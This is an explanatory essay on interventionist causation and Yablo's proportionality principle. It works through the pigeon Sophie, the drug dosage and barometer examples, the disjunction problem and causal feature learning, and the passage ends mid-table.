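# Interventionist Causation and Proportionality: Choosing the Right Level of Description for a Cause

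## Interventions, levels of description and the pigeon example

According to interventionism, one thing causes another if manipulating the first would change the second. The philosopher James Woodward and the computer scientist Judea Pearl are the theory's best-known proponents, and many statisticians and social scientists rely on a similar idea when they design experiments. The philosopher Stephen Yablo introduced a further requirement, proportionality, in his 1992 paper *Mental Causation*. It requires that a cause be described in enough detail to account for its effect, and no more. The two ideas are connected because most events have causes at several levels of detail. A psychologist may trace an arm movement to an intention, a neuroscientist to a pattern of firing in nerve cells, and a physicist could in principle trace it to the motion of particles. Philosophers of science disagree about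 whether one of these levels is the right one to cite, and what would make it right.

In Yablo's own example, a trainer has taught a pigeon, Sophie, to peck at red targets and nothing else. Sophie pecks at a scarlet target. One person explains the peck by the target's red colour, another by its scarlet colour. Both have the facts right, since the target was scarlet and everything scarlet is red. Yablo prefers the first explanation because the second is too narrow. Sophie would also have pecked at a crimson target, and someone who hears only that scarlet caused the peck may well conclude that she would not have.

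Philosophers disagree about how strong that preference should be. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, reads Yablo as ranking the two claims without making proportionality a condition of their truth. In *Proportionality*, a 2021 blog post, Woodward takes Yablo to hold the stronger view that the red claim is true and the scarlet claim false. The stronger reading fits Yablo's later paper *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, which states the principle as a condition every cause must meet. Woodward himself thinks the scarlet claim is true but a worse explanation than the red claim. Deciding between these positions requires a more exact account of what each claim commits its speaker to.

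### Variables and their values

"The target was red" describes a state of the target without specifying the alternative. Interventionists therefore restate causal claims in terms of variables, which are features that can take two or more mutually exclusive values. Woodward represents the red claim with a cause variable RED, whose values are *red* and *not red*, and an effect variable PECK, whose values are *peck* and *no peck*. The scarlet claim needs a different cause variable, SCARLET, with the values *scarlet* and *not scarlet*. A third option is a colour variable with a separate value for every shade in the spectrum.

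An object can have only one value of a variable at a time, so a cannonball cannot weigh both 10 and 20 kilograms. But if two variables are fully distinct, every combination of their values should be conceptually possible. The colour of the target and the ringing of a bell are distinct in this sense, since a red or a blue target can appear with or without the bell. RED and SCARLET are not, because a target cannot be scarlet without being red. Woodward infers that variables related in this way cannot cause one another. The two explanations of Sophie's peck therefore cite variables that divide the possible colours of the same target differently, rather than two separate candidate causes.

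A causal claim may also be about a kind of situation or about one occasion. "Red targets cause Sophie to peck" is a type-level claim, about how two variables are related in general, while "The redness of this target caused this peck" is a single-case claim. Suppose the trainer has also taught Sophie to peck whenever a bell rings, and the bell rings just as the red target appears. Removing the target would not have prevented that peck, but the type-level claim remains true. Because of puzzles like this one, Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, restricted his account to general patterns, while expressing confidence that it would extend to single events. His later definition of a cause is also type-level. Yablo's question concerns a single peck, but his story includes no bell or other second cause, so a type-level answer can be applied to it.

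### What counts as an intervention

A correlation between two variables does not show that changing one would change the other. In the standard example, a fall in atmospheric pressure lowers a barometer's reading and brings on a storm. Low readings and storms therefore go together, but changing the reading by hand neither starts nor stops a storm.

Suppose the pressure is low on 20 days out of 100, and the barometer reads low on exactly those days. Storms occur on 14 of the 20 low-pressure days and on 4 of the other 80. Someone who observes a low reading should expect a storm with probability 14/20, or 0.70. Now suppose someone sets the dial to low every morning, whatever the weather. Storms still occur on 18 days out of 100, so the probability of a storm on a day with a low reading is 0.18. Pearl's notation distinguishes these cases. P(storm | low) = 0.70 is the probability of a storm given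 that an observer *finds* the reading low, and P(storm | do(low)) = 0.18 is its probability given that something has *set* the reading to low.

Pearl models the act of setting a variable as an operation on equations. Each variable in a causal model has an equation that gives its value as a function of its direct causes. In the barometer model, the reading depends on the pressure, and the storm depends on the pressure and other features of the weather. To represent do(low), the modeller replaces the equation for the reading with "reading = low" and leaves the other equations unchanged. The reading does not appear in the equation for the storm, so the probability of a storm does not change.

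An earlier school of philosophers tried to get the same result from human action alone. In 1993, Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed that one event causes another if bringing about the first would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives two counterexamples. An experimenter may freely choose to set the barometer dial according to the air pressure, and the reading will still correlate with storms. Or a doctor may freely give patients an inert drug, and the act of giving it may help them through a placebo effect. In both cases the correlation persists when the agent acts freely, even though the supposed cause does nothing. How the change comes about therefore seems to matter, rather than whether the agent acts freely.

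An intervention is a change to one variable that can affect the outcome only through that variable. Woodward and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock spelled this out as conditions on the process *I* that changes a variable *X* to find out whether *X* causes *Y*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four conditions, each easy to check in Sophie's cage, where a trainer swaps a red card for a blue one.

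- *I* must be the only cause of *X*. The trainer's choice alone fixes the colour of the card.
- *I* must not affect *Y* by a route that bypasses *X*. If the swap makes a noise that frightens Sophie, her failure to peck shows nothing about colour.
- Nothing that affects *Y* by a route bypassing *X* may cause *I*. A trainer who brings out the blue card whenever Sophie looks well fed breaks this rule.
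- *I* must leave the other causes of *Y* as they were, apart from any that lie on the path through *X*. The trainer may not fill the food tray while changing the card.

In his 1997 paper, Woodward also required that *I* not be correlated with other causes of *Y*, even by accident. He thought some correlations have no causal explanation, so ruling out causal links between *I* and those other causes would not be enough. If the blue cards merely happened to come up on afternoons when Sophie was drowsy, the test would still be misleading.

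None of these conditions requires a human agent. A gust of wind that turns the card over may count as an intervention, and even a careful experimenter's action may fail to meet the conditions. The theory can therefore cover causes that nobody can move, such as the moon's pull on the tides. However, all of the conditions are stated in causal terms, so interventionism cannot define causation in non-causal terms, and critics have called it circular. Woodward concedes that the theory is not reductive but denies that the circularity is vicious. To find out whether the colour of the card causes the peck, the trainer has to know other causal facts, for instance about noise and hunger, but need not already know whether colour causes pecking. That seems right, and it describes how experiments add to the causal knowledge an experimenter already has.

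### The minimal condition, and why both colours pass it

Woodward states a minimal condition for causation, M*. *X* causes *Y* in background circumstances *B* if and only if there are two different values of *X*, *x₁* and *x₂*, two different values of *Y*, *y₁* and *y₂*, and some intervention such that, if it changed *X* from *x₁* to *x₂*, *Y* would change from *y₁* to *y₂*. A variable that meets this condition is a difference-maker for *Y*. Whether it does can depend on *B*. If Sophie is blindfolded, changing the card's colour does not affect whether she pecks, so colour is not a cause of pecking in those circumstances.

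By M*, a barometer reading does not cause storms, since no intervention on the reading changes the weather. Woodward's 1997 paper includes an example from physics. The strength of the electric field around a long, straight, uniformly charged wire is λ/(2πε₀r), where λ is the charge per unit of length, r is the distance from the wire and ε₀ is a constant. Doubling the charge density doubles the field, but replacing copper with iron at the same charge density leaves it unchanged, so charge density is a difference-maker for the field and the choice of metal is not.

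But we cannot use this condition to choose between red and scarlet. The table lists four changes of card that the trainer might make and how Sophie, as Yablo describes her, would respond to each.

| Change of card | Does RED change? | Does SCARLET change? | Does PECK change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| scarlet to blue | yes | yes | yes |
| scarlet to crimson | no | yes | no |
| crimson to blue | yes | no | yes |
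| blue to green | no | no | no |

M* requires only one intervention that changes both the candidate cause and the effect. The first row of the table describes such an intervention for both RED and SCARLET, so both count as causes of PECK. PECK changes in exactly the rows where RED changes, but SCARLET changes in one row where PECK does not and stays the same in another where the pecking stops. M* is an existence claim, so this mismatch does not keep SCARLET from counting as a cause.

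The condition does not favor coarse descriptions either. Yablo imagines a pigeon that pecks only at crimson patches. "Crimson" describes the cause of its pecking better than the broader "red", but swapping a crimson card for a blue one changes RED and stops the pecking, so RED passes again. Yablo finds it absurd to conclude that the patch's redness made no difference to such a bird, and M* also counts redness as making a difference.

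One response is to tighten the definition until only one candidate remains. List and Menzies do this in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* with a stricter test, which the specific shade fails. Woodward keeps the weak definition and treats fit as a separate matter, so one true causal claim can fit better than another. The claim that scarlet caused the peck is therefore false on the strict view but true on Woodward's, although it leaves out that other reds would have worked as well.

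### Fixing the contrast

Each change in the table is from one thing to another, and whether something counts as a cause depends on both. The alternative to which we compare a cause or an effect is its contrast. The target being scarlet rather than blue made a difference to whether Sophie pecked, but its being scarlet rather than crimson did not. If we score a peck as 1 and no peck as 0, the effect of changing *X* from *x′* to *x* in background *B* is the value of *Y* under do(*x*) minus its value under do(*x′*). This is 1 − 0 = 1 for scarlet against blue and 1 − 1 = 0 for scarlet against crimson.

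The contrast in the effect must also be specified before levels are compared. So far the contrast has been between Sophie pecking and not pecking. Suppose now that she pecks harder at bright reds than at dark ones, and we want to explain why she pecked hard rather than softly. Changing the target from scarlet to crimson may now change the effect. RED does not distinguish these shades, so the best variable is one at a lower level of description, with a separate value for each shade. Woodward accordingly applies proportionality only to an effect specified in advance, and he points out that a cause variable may suit one effect well and another badly.

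The choice of level is partly a matter of taste, because people choose which effect to ask about, and nothing about the pigeon requires them to care about the force of its peck. But once they have chosen an effect, the right level depends on what Sophie would do when shown various cards, which the trainer can test. Some disputes about levels may arise only because the two sides have different effects in mind. For example, a neuroscientist explaining the exact path of an arm and a psychologist explaining which object the arm reached for need not disagree.

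### Supervenience and realizers

Red and scarlet are one example of a more general relation between levels. The amount of money in a purse and the notes and coins that make it up are another. The amount cannot change unless the notes or coins change, so philosophers say that it *supervenes* on them. A higher-level property supervenes on lower-level ones when it cannot differ without some difference in them. The notes and coins can change without changing the amount, since ten euros can be a single note, two five-euro notes or a handful of coins. This is *multiple realization*. Each collection of notes and coins that adds up to ten euros is a *realizer* of the amount, meaning the lower-level state that makes it up on that occasion. At a ticket window with a ten-euro fare, whether the customer gets a ticket depends only on the amount, but at a machine that takes only coins, the realizer matters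 as well.

Philosophers most want to understand the case of minds and brains. Following Woodward, List and Menzies discuss experiments by the neuroscientist Richard Andersen and his colleagues at Caltech, who recorded from single neurons in monkeys' parietal reach region. This brain region encodes plans to reach for particular targets, such as a piece of fruit in a certain place. Andersen's group wrote a program that related the recorded firing to the intentions revealed by the monkeys' movements. The program then predicted which of eight targets a monkey would reach for with 67.5% accuracy, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The signals were average firing rates, and very different sequences of individual spikes can produce the same average, so one intention has many possible realizers at the level of single neurons. When the monkey reaches, its intention and one particular pattern of firing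 are both present, much as redness and scarlet are both present on Sophie's card.

It is open to question how closely the relation between mind and brain parallels the pigeon example. Yablo treats the mental and the neural as he treats red and scarlet, as a general property and a specific version of it, so having the specific one logically guarantees having the general one. List and Menzies think this assumes too much, because many physicalists hold only the weaker, contingent claim that mental properties supervene on physical ones in worlds relevantly like the actual one. They prefer a test of causes that does not depend on Yablo's account. The pigeon example is therefore a reliable guide to the logic of levels, but it does not by itself establish that intentions relate to neurons as colours relate to shades.

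Supervenience also means that an experimenter cannot intervene on the higher-level variable without changing its realizer. Nobody can change the amount of money in a purse while leaving every note and coin in place, or turn a red card blue while keeping its shade. This lends some support to the philosopher Jaegwon Kim's argument that if the physical state is already sufficient for the effect, the property that supervenes on it makes no further causal contribution.

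### The order of the work

Defending "red" against "scarlet", or an intention against a firing pattern, takes several steps that build on one another. The natural first step is to test whether a cause that somebody has already named is described in too much or too little detail for a fixed effect. Often it is, and the investigator then has to build a better variable from the results of interventions, by grouping together the states that lead to the same outcome. Real systems are seldom as simple as Sophie's case, and where no grouping fits exactly, the investigator has to grade the imperfect candidates against each other. Kim's challenge is worth taking up only after that, because a reply to it depends on how well the higher-level variable fits and on how much its realizers matter. The last step is to ask what a favourable verdict establishes, especially when someone knows the whole physical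 mechanism and could cite that instead.

The same sequence applies to goals. If we say that a monkey moved its arm because its goal was to get the fruit, we cite a high-level cause that could be realized in a great many ways. Whether that is the right cause to cite depends first on whether a goal can be a variable, with definite values that an intervention could change.

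## Testing whether a named cause has the right amount of detail

Woodward's minimal condition counts both the redness and the scarletness of the target as causes of Sophie's peck, so a further test is needed to decide which description has the right amount of detail. Yablo proposes comparing the named cause with broader and narrower descriptions of the same state. List and Menzies propose checking whether the effect occurs when the cause is present and doesn't occur when it is absent. The two tests agree about Sophie but disagree about some odder cases, and each has problems.

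### Yablo's test

Philosophers call a broad property such as red a *determinable*, and the narrower properties that fall under it, such as scarlet and crimson, its *determinates*. The terms are relative, so red is a determinable of scarlet and a determinate of coloured.

Yablo's basic notion is screening off. One candidate cause screens off another from an effect if, had the first occurred without the second, the effect would still have occurred. Red screens off scarlet from Sophie's peck, because she would also have pecked at a red card of some other shade. Three definitions from 1997, which *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* quotes, build on this:

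- A cause is *required* for an effect if none of its determinables screens it off.
- A cause is *enough* for an effect if it screens off all of its determinates.
- A cause is *proportional* to an effect if it is both required and enough.

A cause that is not required includes more detail than the effect needed, and one that is not enough includes too little. In his 2001 paper, Yablo calls the broader property a "part" of the narrower one, in the way that Socrates' drinking the hemlock is part of his guzzling it, but the test is the same. The table applies the test to three descriptions of Sophie's scarlet card.

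| Named cause | Is it required? | Is it enough? |
|---|---|---|
| scarlet | No. She would have pecked at a red card that was not scarlet, so red screens scarlet off. | Yes. She would have pecked at a slightly different scarlet. |
| red | Yes. She might not have pecked at a coloured card that was not red. | Yes. She would have pecked at any other shade of red. |
| coloured | Yes. She would not have pecked at a plain white card. | No. A blue card is coloured, and she ignores blue cards. |

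Yablo (1992) also required that the effect be contingent on the cause, meaning that it would not have occurred without the cause, and that the cause be adequate, meaning that if the cause had been absent, it would still have been true that, had it occurred, the effect would have followed. He motivated adequacy with a boiler whose safety valve normally opens fast. A freak misalignment of molecules stiffens the valve, it opens too slowly, and the boiler explodes. The valve's slow opening caused the explosion, but its opening did not. Jäger (2021), in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, argues that both extra conditions are redundant. Had the valve opened, but not slowly, the boiler would not have exploded, so the valve's opening is not enough for the explosion and is already ruled out without adequacy.

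### List and Menzies's test and the drug example

List and Menzies wanted a test that does not rely on determinables. On their account, the presence of a property F makes a difference to the presence of a property G if and only if two things hold:

- *Presence condition*: if F were present, G would be present.
- *Absence condition*: if F were absent, G would be absent.

They first state these conditions in terms of relevantly similar situations. In Sophie's case, these might be situations in which she has had the same training, sees the targets in the same setting and is under no confounding influence. In all such situations she pecks if and only if the target is red, so redness makes a difference. The particular shade fails the absence condition because she also pecks at other shades of red.

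List and Menzies's drug example shows the different role of each condition. A patient can take 0, 50, 100, 150 or 200 mg of a drug. Doses of 150 mg or more cure the illness, and lower doses do not. One patient takes 150 mg and recovers. The first three rows below are List and Menzies's own candidates for what made the difference, and the last is added here.

| Named cause | Doses covered | Presence condition | Absence condition |
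|---|---|---|---|
| more than 50 mg | 100, 150, 200 | fails: 100 mg does not cure | holds: 0 and 50 mg do not cure |
| exactly 150 mg | 150 | holds | fails: 200 mg also cures |
| at least 150 mg | 150, 200 | holds | holds |
| 100 or 150 mg | 100, 150 | fails: 100 mg does not cure | fails: 200 mg also cures |

A description that fails the presence condition is too broad, because it includes cases without the effect. A description that fails the absence condition is too narrow, because it leaves out cases with the effect. The description in the last row has both faults. Removing 100 mg from it would correct the first fault, but correcting the second also requires adding 200 mg.

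"More than 100 mg" also passes, because it covers the same two doses as "at least 150 mg". If the clinic began to stock 125 mg tablets, only "more than 100 mg" would cover the new dose, and the responses of patients who took it would show which description was right. The result of the test therefore depends on which alternatives the investigator considers, and this dependence causes several of the problems below.

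### Why the presence condition needs weak centring

The presence condition causes trouble when we read it as an ordinary counterfactual. In the standard account of counterfactuals, by the philosopher David Lewis, possible worlds (complete ways things might have gone) lie in nested spheres around the actual world, with more similar worlds closer in. "If P were the case, Q would be the case" is true if Q holds in all the closest worlds where P holds. Lewis also assumed *strong centring*, which means that no other world is as similar to the actual world as the actual world is to itself, so the innermost sphere contains only the actual world.

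The patient in the earlier example took 150 mg and recovered. The counterfactual "if he had taken more than 50 mg, he would have recovered" is true of him. He did take more than 50 mg, so the closest world in which he does so is the actual one, where he recovered. The same reasoning applies to any description that fits the dose he took. The presence condition is therefore trivially met whenever the cause and the effect have both occurred. Only the absence condition can rule anything out, and "more than 50 mg" meets it. "Coloured" would likewise pass as a cause of Sophie's peck.

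List and Menzies repair this by weakening Lewis's assumption. Under *weak centring*, every sphere must contain the actual world, but the innermost may also contain other worlds. If it includes worlds in which the patient took 100 mg, then "more than 50 mg" fails, as it should.

List and Menzies need to give up strong centring so that the counterfactual version of their test matches the version about similar situations, but they also give independent reasons for doing so. One starts from Lewis's remark that some differences between worlds should count for nothing when we judge their similarity. They argue that worlds that differ from ours only in those ways belong in the innermost sphere. Another reason is that strong centring protects a bad inference. It does not follow from "if I stirred sugar into my tea, it would taste sweet" that the tea would taste sweet if I stirred in sugar and castor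 oil. Under strong centring, this inference can never fail when the speaker has actually added both. List and Menzies think the inference is equally bad whether or not the speaker has done so. They add that people who use counterfactuals to predict and decide do not yet know which case they are in.

Jäger is unconvinced. He points out that Lewis had already answered the argument from similarity by noting that even if some differences do not count, there may be no worlds that differ from ours in those respects alone. Someone who believes that the tea is sweet can also reasonably become more confident in the counterfactual on learning that it contains sugar and castor oil. He also thinks ordinary speech supports Lewis. Suppose Anna bets Beth a dollar that if she flicked the switch, the light would come on. Anna flicks it, and the light comes on. Nobody would think that Beth had won, even if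 she refused to pay because the cable was brittle and the bulb loose, so the light could easily have stayed off.

His larger complaint is that weak centring adds a free parameter, the size of the innermost sphere, which nothing in List and Menzies's account determines. A person waves for a taxi, and we ask whether the cause was the intention to wave for a taxi or merely the intention to wave.

- If the innermost sphere contains only worlds where the person waves for a taxi, both intentions pass.
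- If it also contains worlds where the person means to wave at a friend across the street, the intention to wave fails and the intention to wave for a taxi passes.
- If it is large enough to contain worlds where the person means to hail a taxi but a sudden weakness or a friend's arrival prevents it, both fail.

Jäger also proves that whenever a narrow cause and a broader one both pass, some adjustment of the innermost sphere will make exactly one of them fail.

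The bet is good evidence about the English word "if", but it is a weaker objection to the test. List and Menzies could stop claiming to analyse ordinary counterfactuals and return to their first formulation, in which the innermost sphere is the range of situations the investigator means to cover. Woodward's minimal condition is similarly relative to background circumstances. But two investigators who agree on all the facts may then disagree about what made the difference because they chose different ranges. That is tolerable if proportionality only ranks explanations, as Woodward thinks, and harder to accept if it decides which causal claims are true.

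### The two-disk box and sloppy Socrates

Jäger's other main objection concerns the absence condition. Scientists put a crimson disk and a blue disk into a box, pull one out at random and show it to Sophie. They draw the crimson disk, and she pecks. Had the disk not been crimson, it would have been blue, and she would not have pecked. Being crimson therefore meets the absence condition. It also meets the presence condition, so it counts as a difference-maker, even though Sophie's training has not changed and she still pecks at any shade of red.

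List and Menzies assumed that if a crimson target had not been crimson, it would have been another shade of red. They acknowledge this assumption and consider it natural, but the box makes it false. The drug example can be changed in the same way. If the patient's doctor had been deciding between 100 and 150 mg, the alternative to exactly 150 mg would have been 100 mg, which would have left the patient ill. "Exactly 150 mg" would then pass the test.

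Yablo described a case like this in 1992. Socrates guzzles the hemlock and dies. Ordinarily the guzzling fails the absence condition, because if he had not guzzled the hemlock he would have drunk it at a normal pace and died anyway. But suppose Socrates cannot drink without guzzling. If he had not guzzled, he would not have drunk at all, and he would have lived. The guzzling now meets the condition, although how fast he drinks has no bearing on what the poison does.

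Yablo's own test, screening off, gives the right answer in both cases because it removes the detail while holding the broader cause fixed. Socrates would still have died if he had drunk the hemlock without guzzling it, however unlikely that was. Sophie would still have pecked at a disk that was red but not crimson, although the box contained no such disk.

An interventionist can reach the same result in another way. A trainer who wants to know what Sophie responds to can fetch a scarlet disk from outside the box, even if nobody would otherwise have done so. *Proportionality in Causation, Part I*, a survey of the competing theories, makes a similar point about a bridge that collapses when a bolt suddenly snaps. A gradual snap should count as a relevant alternative even if this bolt would never have snapped gradually. The survey concludes that the relevant alternatives are not just those that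 ordinary counterfactuals would pick out, and that it is hard to say in general what they are. They are easier to identify for a particular experiment, because the experimenter can list the alternatives to try.

### Red, or has a worm attached

Yablo's test has trouble with artificially broad descriptions. Suppose Sophie always pecks at worms. The property of being red *or having a worm attached* is broader than red, since every red target has it. If a target had this property without being red, it would have a worm attached, and Sophie would still peck. "Red or has a worm attached" therefore screens off red, and red is not required for the peck. Jäger credits this objection, now known as the *disjunction problem*, to a 1998 paper by the philosopher Matthew McGrath.

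Any state that would make Sophie peck without a red target, such as a muscle spasm, would serve as well as the worm. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, the companion survey, quotes a version from the philosopher Laura Franklin-Hall in which the broad cause is a red target, or food, or a tickle on the chin, or electrical stimulation of the cerebellum. If broader is always better so long as the effect still follows, then the best description of any cause is a list of everything that would have produced the effect. The first survey adds a variant that needs no second stimulus. Someone throws a rock, and it hits a window and breaks it. Had the rock hit the window without anyone throwing it, the window would still have broken, so "someone threw the rock or it hit the window" screens off the throw. Since nearly every cause works through some intermediate step, nearly every cause would fail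 the test.

List and Menzies's test has a milder form of the problem. If worms are so rare that no relevantly similar situation includes one, then "red" and "red or has a worm attached" both pass, so the test doesn't favor the natural cause over the artificial one. If some relevantly similar situations do include worms, Sophie will peck at a blue target with a worm on it, so "red" fails the absence condition and the artificial cause passes.

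### Jäger's repair

Jäger keeps Yablo's approach but excludes artificial properties as rival causes. In his version, a cause is required for an effect if, for every broader event *that is not badly disjunctive*, the effect would not have occurred had the broader event occurred without the cause. A cause is enough for an effect if no narrower event is required for that effect. As in Yablo's version, a proportional cause must be both required and enough. "Red or has a worm attached" is badly disjunctive, so it cannot screen off red, and red is required again.

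This version does not need weak centring. "Coloured" fails because the peck requires something narrower, red, and we establish this by considering coloured targets that are not red. The actual target was red, so the actual world is not among these cases and cannot make the answer trivial. This version also implies the absence condition. Some event, such as the world's existing, must occur whatever else happens, and every other event guarantees it. This event is as broad as an event can be, and it is not gerrymandered. If a cause is required, the effect would not have occurred had the world existed without that cause, which means the effect would not have occurred without the cause.

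Jäger accepts that, under the repair, the proportional cause is a long conjunction of everything the peck needed. Sophie would not have pecked if something had immobilized her, so the peck required that "the target is red and Sophie can move", not just that the target is red. Even that longer description is not enough, because the target must also be near enough to reach and bright enough to see. Jäger calls the full conjunction the whole cause, in contrast to contributing causes such as redness. He regards selecting one contributing cause from among the background conditions as a separate task from choosing a level of detail.

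Treating blindfolds and broken legs as background conditions is reasonable, but the second survey describes a harder case from Bram Vaassen. A few of the physically possible ways for a red target to appear involve a stray particle energetic enough to kill the pigeon. A "normal" presentation of a red target, one without the particle, is therefore more proportional to the peck than a presentation of a red target. This unwanted detail concerns how the cause itself comes about, so we cannot treat it as a background condition. The obvious response is to exclude such cases from the range of alternatives, but then we must again ask how to fix the range.

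### What it costs to rely on natural properties

This test depends on what makes a disjunction bad. Jäger stays largely neutral but offers a definition adapted from the philosopher Rae Langton and Lewis. It uses Lewis's notion of *naturalness*, the degree to which a property corresponds to a real division in the world. An event is badly disjunctive if we can divide it into alternatives that are all much more natural than the event. For example, being red and having a worm attached are each much more natural than the disjunction "being red or having a worm attached". Red also divides into shades, but these are not much more natural than red.

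McGrath considered a general ban on disjunctive causes but rejected it because it might also rule out pain as a cause. Perhaps the best reason to think pain is a broader property than any of the brain states that realize it is that it is the disjunction of them all. Jäger replies that only bad disjunctions are barred, and that pain is at least as natural as the detailed neural states, and probably more so. The reply is plausible, but Jäger supports it mainly with intuitions about examples. Someone who doubts that mental properties have any role of their own will probably also doubt that they are more natural than neural ones. So in the disputes about mind and brain that made proportionality interesting, the test gives a clear result only for people who already agree on a good deal.

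According to the second survey, several interventionists find naturalness too mysterious to use in a theory of causation, although it is no more mysterious than laws or counterfactuals, which such theories use freely. The survey also describes a more serious problem, which is that naturalness may not exclude all the descriptions it should. Socrates died because he drank hemlock, but he would also have died if he had drunk some other poison, so "he drank some poison" screens off "he drank hemlock". Drinking poison does not seem an unnatural sort of event, yet most people would accept the claim that he died because he drank hemlock, and might prefer it.

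Naturalness can also change for reasons unrelated to the effect. Suppose a pigeon has learned to peck at red targets and at yellow ones. The property "red or yellow" looks like a mere list. Now suppose physicists discover that all and only red or yellow objects reflect a special kind of photon, although the pigeon's eye does not respond to that feature of the light. The property has become more natural, but it seems no better as an explanation of the pecking. The survey credits this point to Verónica Gómez Sánchez.

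Another way to keep the lists out is to require that a cause be *cohesive*, meaning roughly that the different ways of realizing it resemble one another. This needs a measure of resemblance, and philosophers disagree about whether that measure comes from physics or from the science that studies the effect, such as psychology. Touborg (2022), in *Relativizing proportionality to a domain of events*, instead develops a suggestion from Yablo's early work and judges a cause only against a specified set of alternatives. The worm then does not matter if it is not in that set, but the verdict depends on who chose the set.

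Woodward recommends looking at how scientists choose variables. They use separate variables for things they can manipulate independently and for things that work by different pathways. This handles the worm case well, because a trainer can attach a worm to a blue card or take one off a red card, so COLOUR and WORM should be separate variables. It also gives a reason to prefer hemlock to "some poison", since different poisons act on the body in different ways and a person could drink two of them. But it is not obvious when two pathways are different. Scarlet and crimson light also affect the eye somewhat differently, so someone who counted pathways strictly enough would have to split up red. Even so, Woodward's proposal seems the best of these for an interventionist, because experiments can often show whether two things can vary separately.

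### Irrelevant details and second causes

Some descriptions pass despite including an irrelevant detail, because that detail never varies. The second survey's example is the claim that a red target *together with the existence of black holes* caused Sophie to peck. Black holes exist in every relevantly similar situation, so this combination is present exactly when the target is red and meets both of List and Menzies's conditions. It fails Yablo's test, because Sophie would have pecked at a red target in a world without black holes.

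Yablo's test cannot rule out a coin's value as a cause of the sound the coin makes when it hits the floor. The sound depends on the coin's size and shape. In a given country, a coin's value is correlated with its size and shape, so if the coin had had a different value, it would probably have sounded different. Yablo compares only causes where one is broader or narrower than the other, and size and shape are neither broader nor narrower than value. We can rule out value by considering an intervention. If a government changes what the coin is worth without altering the metal, the sound stays the same. The value is therefore not a cause of the sound, so the question of how much detail it contains does not arise.

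Backup causes produce the opposite error, making a genuine cause fail the test. When the bell rings just as the red card appears, Sophie would have pecked at a card of any colour, so red fails the absence condition. Red also fails Yablo's test, because she would have pecked at a coloured card that was not red. Yablo knew of this difficulty in his 1992 paper and said only that we should *normally* prefer the more proportional of two candidates. List and Menzies, and also Jäger, restrict their accounts to simple systems without such backups. In an experiment, the usual remedy is to silence the bell before testing the colour.

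### A checklist for a named cause

The order of the questions in the table matters. Asking about detail is worthwhile only after the first three have established that there is a cause to assess and which alternatives to compare it with.

| What to ask | Sign of failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Does changing the named cause, and nothing else that bears on the effect, change the effect? | The effect stays the same. | the coin's value and its sound |
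| Would something else have produced the effect anyway? | The effect still occurs when the named cause is gone, but not once the backup is gone too. | the bell that rings as the red card appears |
| Have we considered the alternatives that someone could bring about, as well as those that happened to be available? | The verdict changes when we add one. | the crimson disk in a box with only a blue one |
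| Does the effect still occur if we keep a broader feature and change the detail? | It does, so the description is too narrow. | "scarlet"; "exactly 150 mg" |
| Does the effect ever fail to occur if we keep the named cause and vary the way it comes about? | It does, so the description is too broad. | "coloured"; "more than 50 mg" |
| If a broader description seems to do better, does it join things that can vary separately? | It does, so it is no reason to give up the named cause. | "red or has a worm attached" |

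## Building the best-fitting cause variable from the results of interventions

The checklist helps only once somebody has named a cause. Sometimes nobody has a candidate, or the named cause fails and nobody has a replacement. For example, something in a digital image may make a person or an animal respond, but the image may contain millions of pixels that are not already grouped into features. In *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014) proposed a way to construct the relevant feature from the results of interventions. Their method, causal feature learning, works on any collection of detailed states that an experimenter can set, including the colours of Sophie's cards.

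### Grouping states by their effects

The experimenter fixes an effect, such as whether Sophie pecks, and then takes three steps:

1. List the detailed states that might bring the effect about.
2. Find the probability of each outcome when an intervention sets each state.
3. Put two states in the same group if those probabilities are equal, and in different groups if they are not.

Two states *x₁* and *x₂* belong to the same group if and only if P(*Y* = *y* | do(*x₁*)) = P(*Y* = *y* | do(*x₂*)) for every value *y* of the effect *Y*. Each group becomes one value of a new variable.

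Suppose Sophie's training was imperfect, so she sometimes ignores a red card and sometimes pecks at a card of another colour. The trainer shows her each of four shades many times.

| Shade the trainer sets | Probability of a peck |
|---|---|
| scarlet | 0.9 |
| crimson | 0.9 |
| cyan | 0.1 |
| lime | 0.1 |

Scarlet and crimson form one group, and cyan and lime form another. The new variable has two values, "red" and "not red". There are 15 ways to divide four shades into groups, and the next table compares five of them.

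| Grouping | Does a group mix different effects? | Does it separate shades with the same effect? |
|---|---|---|
| scarlet and crimson; cyan and lime | no | no |
| scarlet; crimson; cyan and lime | no | yes, scarlet from crimson |
| each shade on its own | no | yes, in both pairs |
| scarlet; crimson, cyan and lime | yes, 0.9 with 0.1 | yes, scarlet from crimson |
| all four together | yes, 0.9 with 0.1 | no |

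Only four of the 15 groupings keep the 0.9 shades separate from the 0.1 shades, and the coarsest of these divides the shades into red and not red. The trainer did not need the word "red" to find this division. If lime cards had also produced pecks 90% of the time, the best grouping would have put scarlet, crimson and lime together, and English has no word for that group.

With real counts, the trainer has to decide whether a difference is due to chance, for example if Sophie pecks at 91 of 100 scarlet cards and 88 of 100 crimson ones. Nobody can test every possible image or every point on the colour spectrum, so researchers also have to make assumptions to generalise from the states they have tested. *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (2025), for instance, assumes that there are finitely many groups and that the probabilities change smoothly from one state to the next except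 at certain boundaries. Where the second assumption fails, a state's effect can't be inferred reliably from the effects of its neighbours.

### Why the probabilities must come from interventions

The same procedure could be applied to records of what followed each state without intervention, but it could then produce the wrong variable. Chalupka and colleagues illustrate this with images that may contain a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, both or neither. The horizontal bar makes a certain behaviour more likely. The vertical bar has no effect on it, but appears exactly when a hidden cause that also makes the behaviour more likely is present.

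To see what goes wrong, suppose that the behaviour has a baseline probability of 0.1, that a horizontal bar adds 0.4, and that the hidden cause, which is present half the time, adds 0.3.

| Image | Probability of the behaviour when someone comes across the image | Probability when an experimenter sets the image |
|---|---|---|
| no bars | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| vertical bar only | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| horizontal bar only | 0.50 | 0.65 |
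| both bars | 0.80 | 0.65 |

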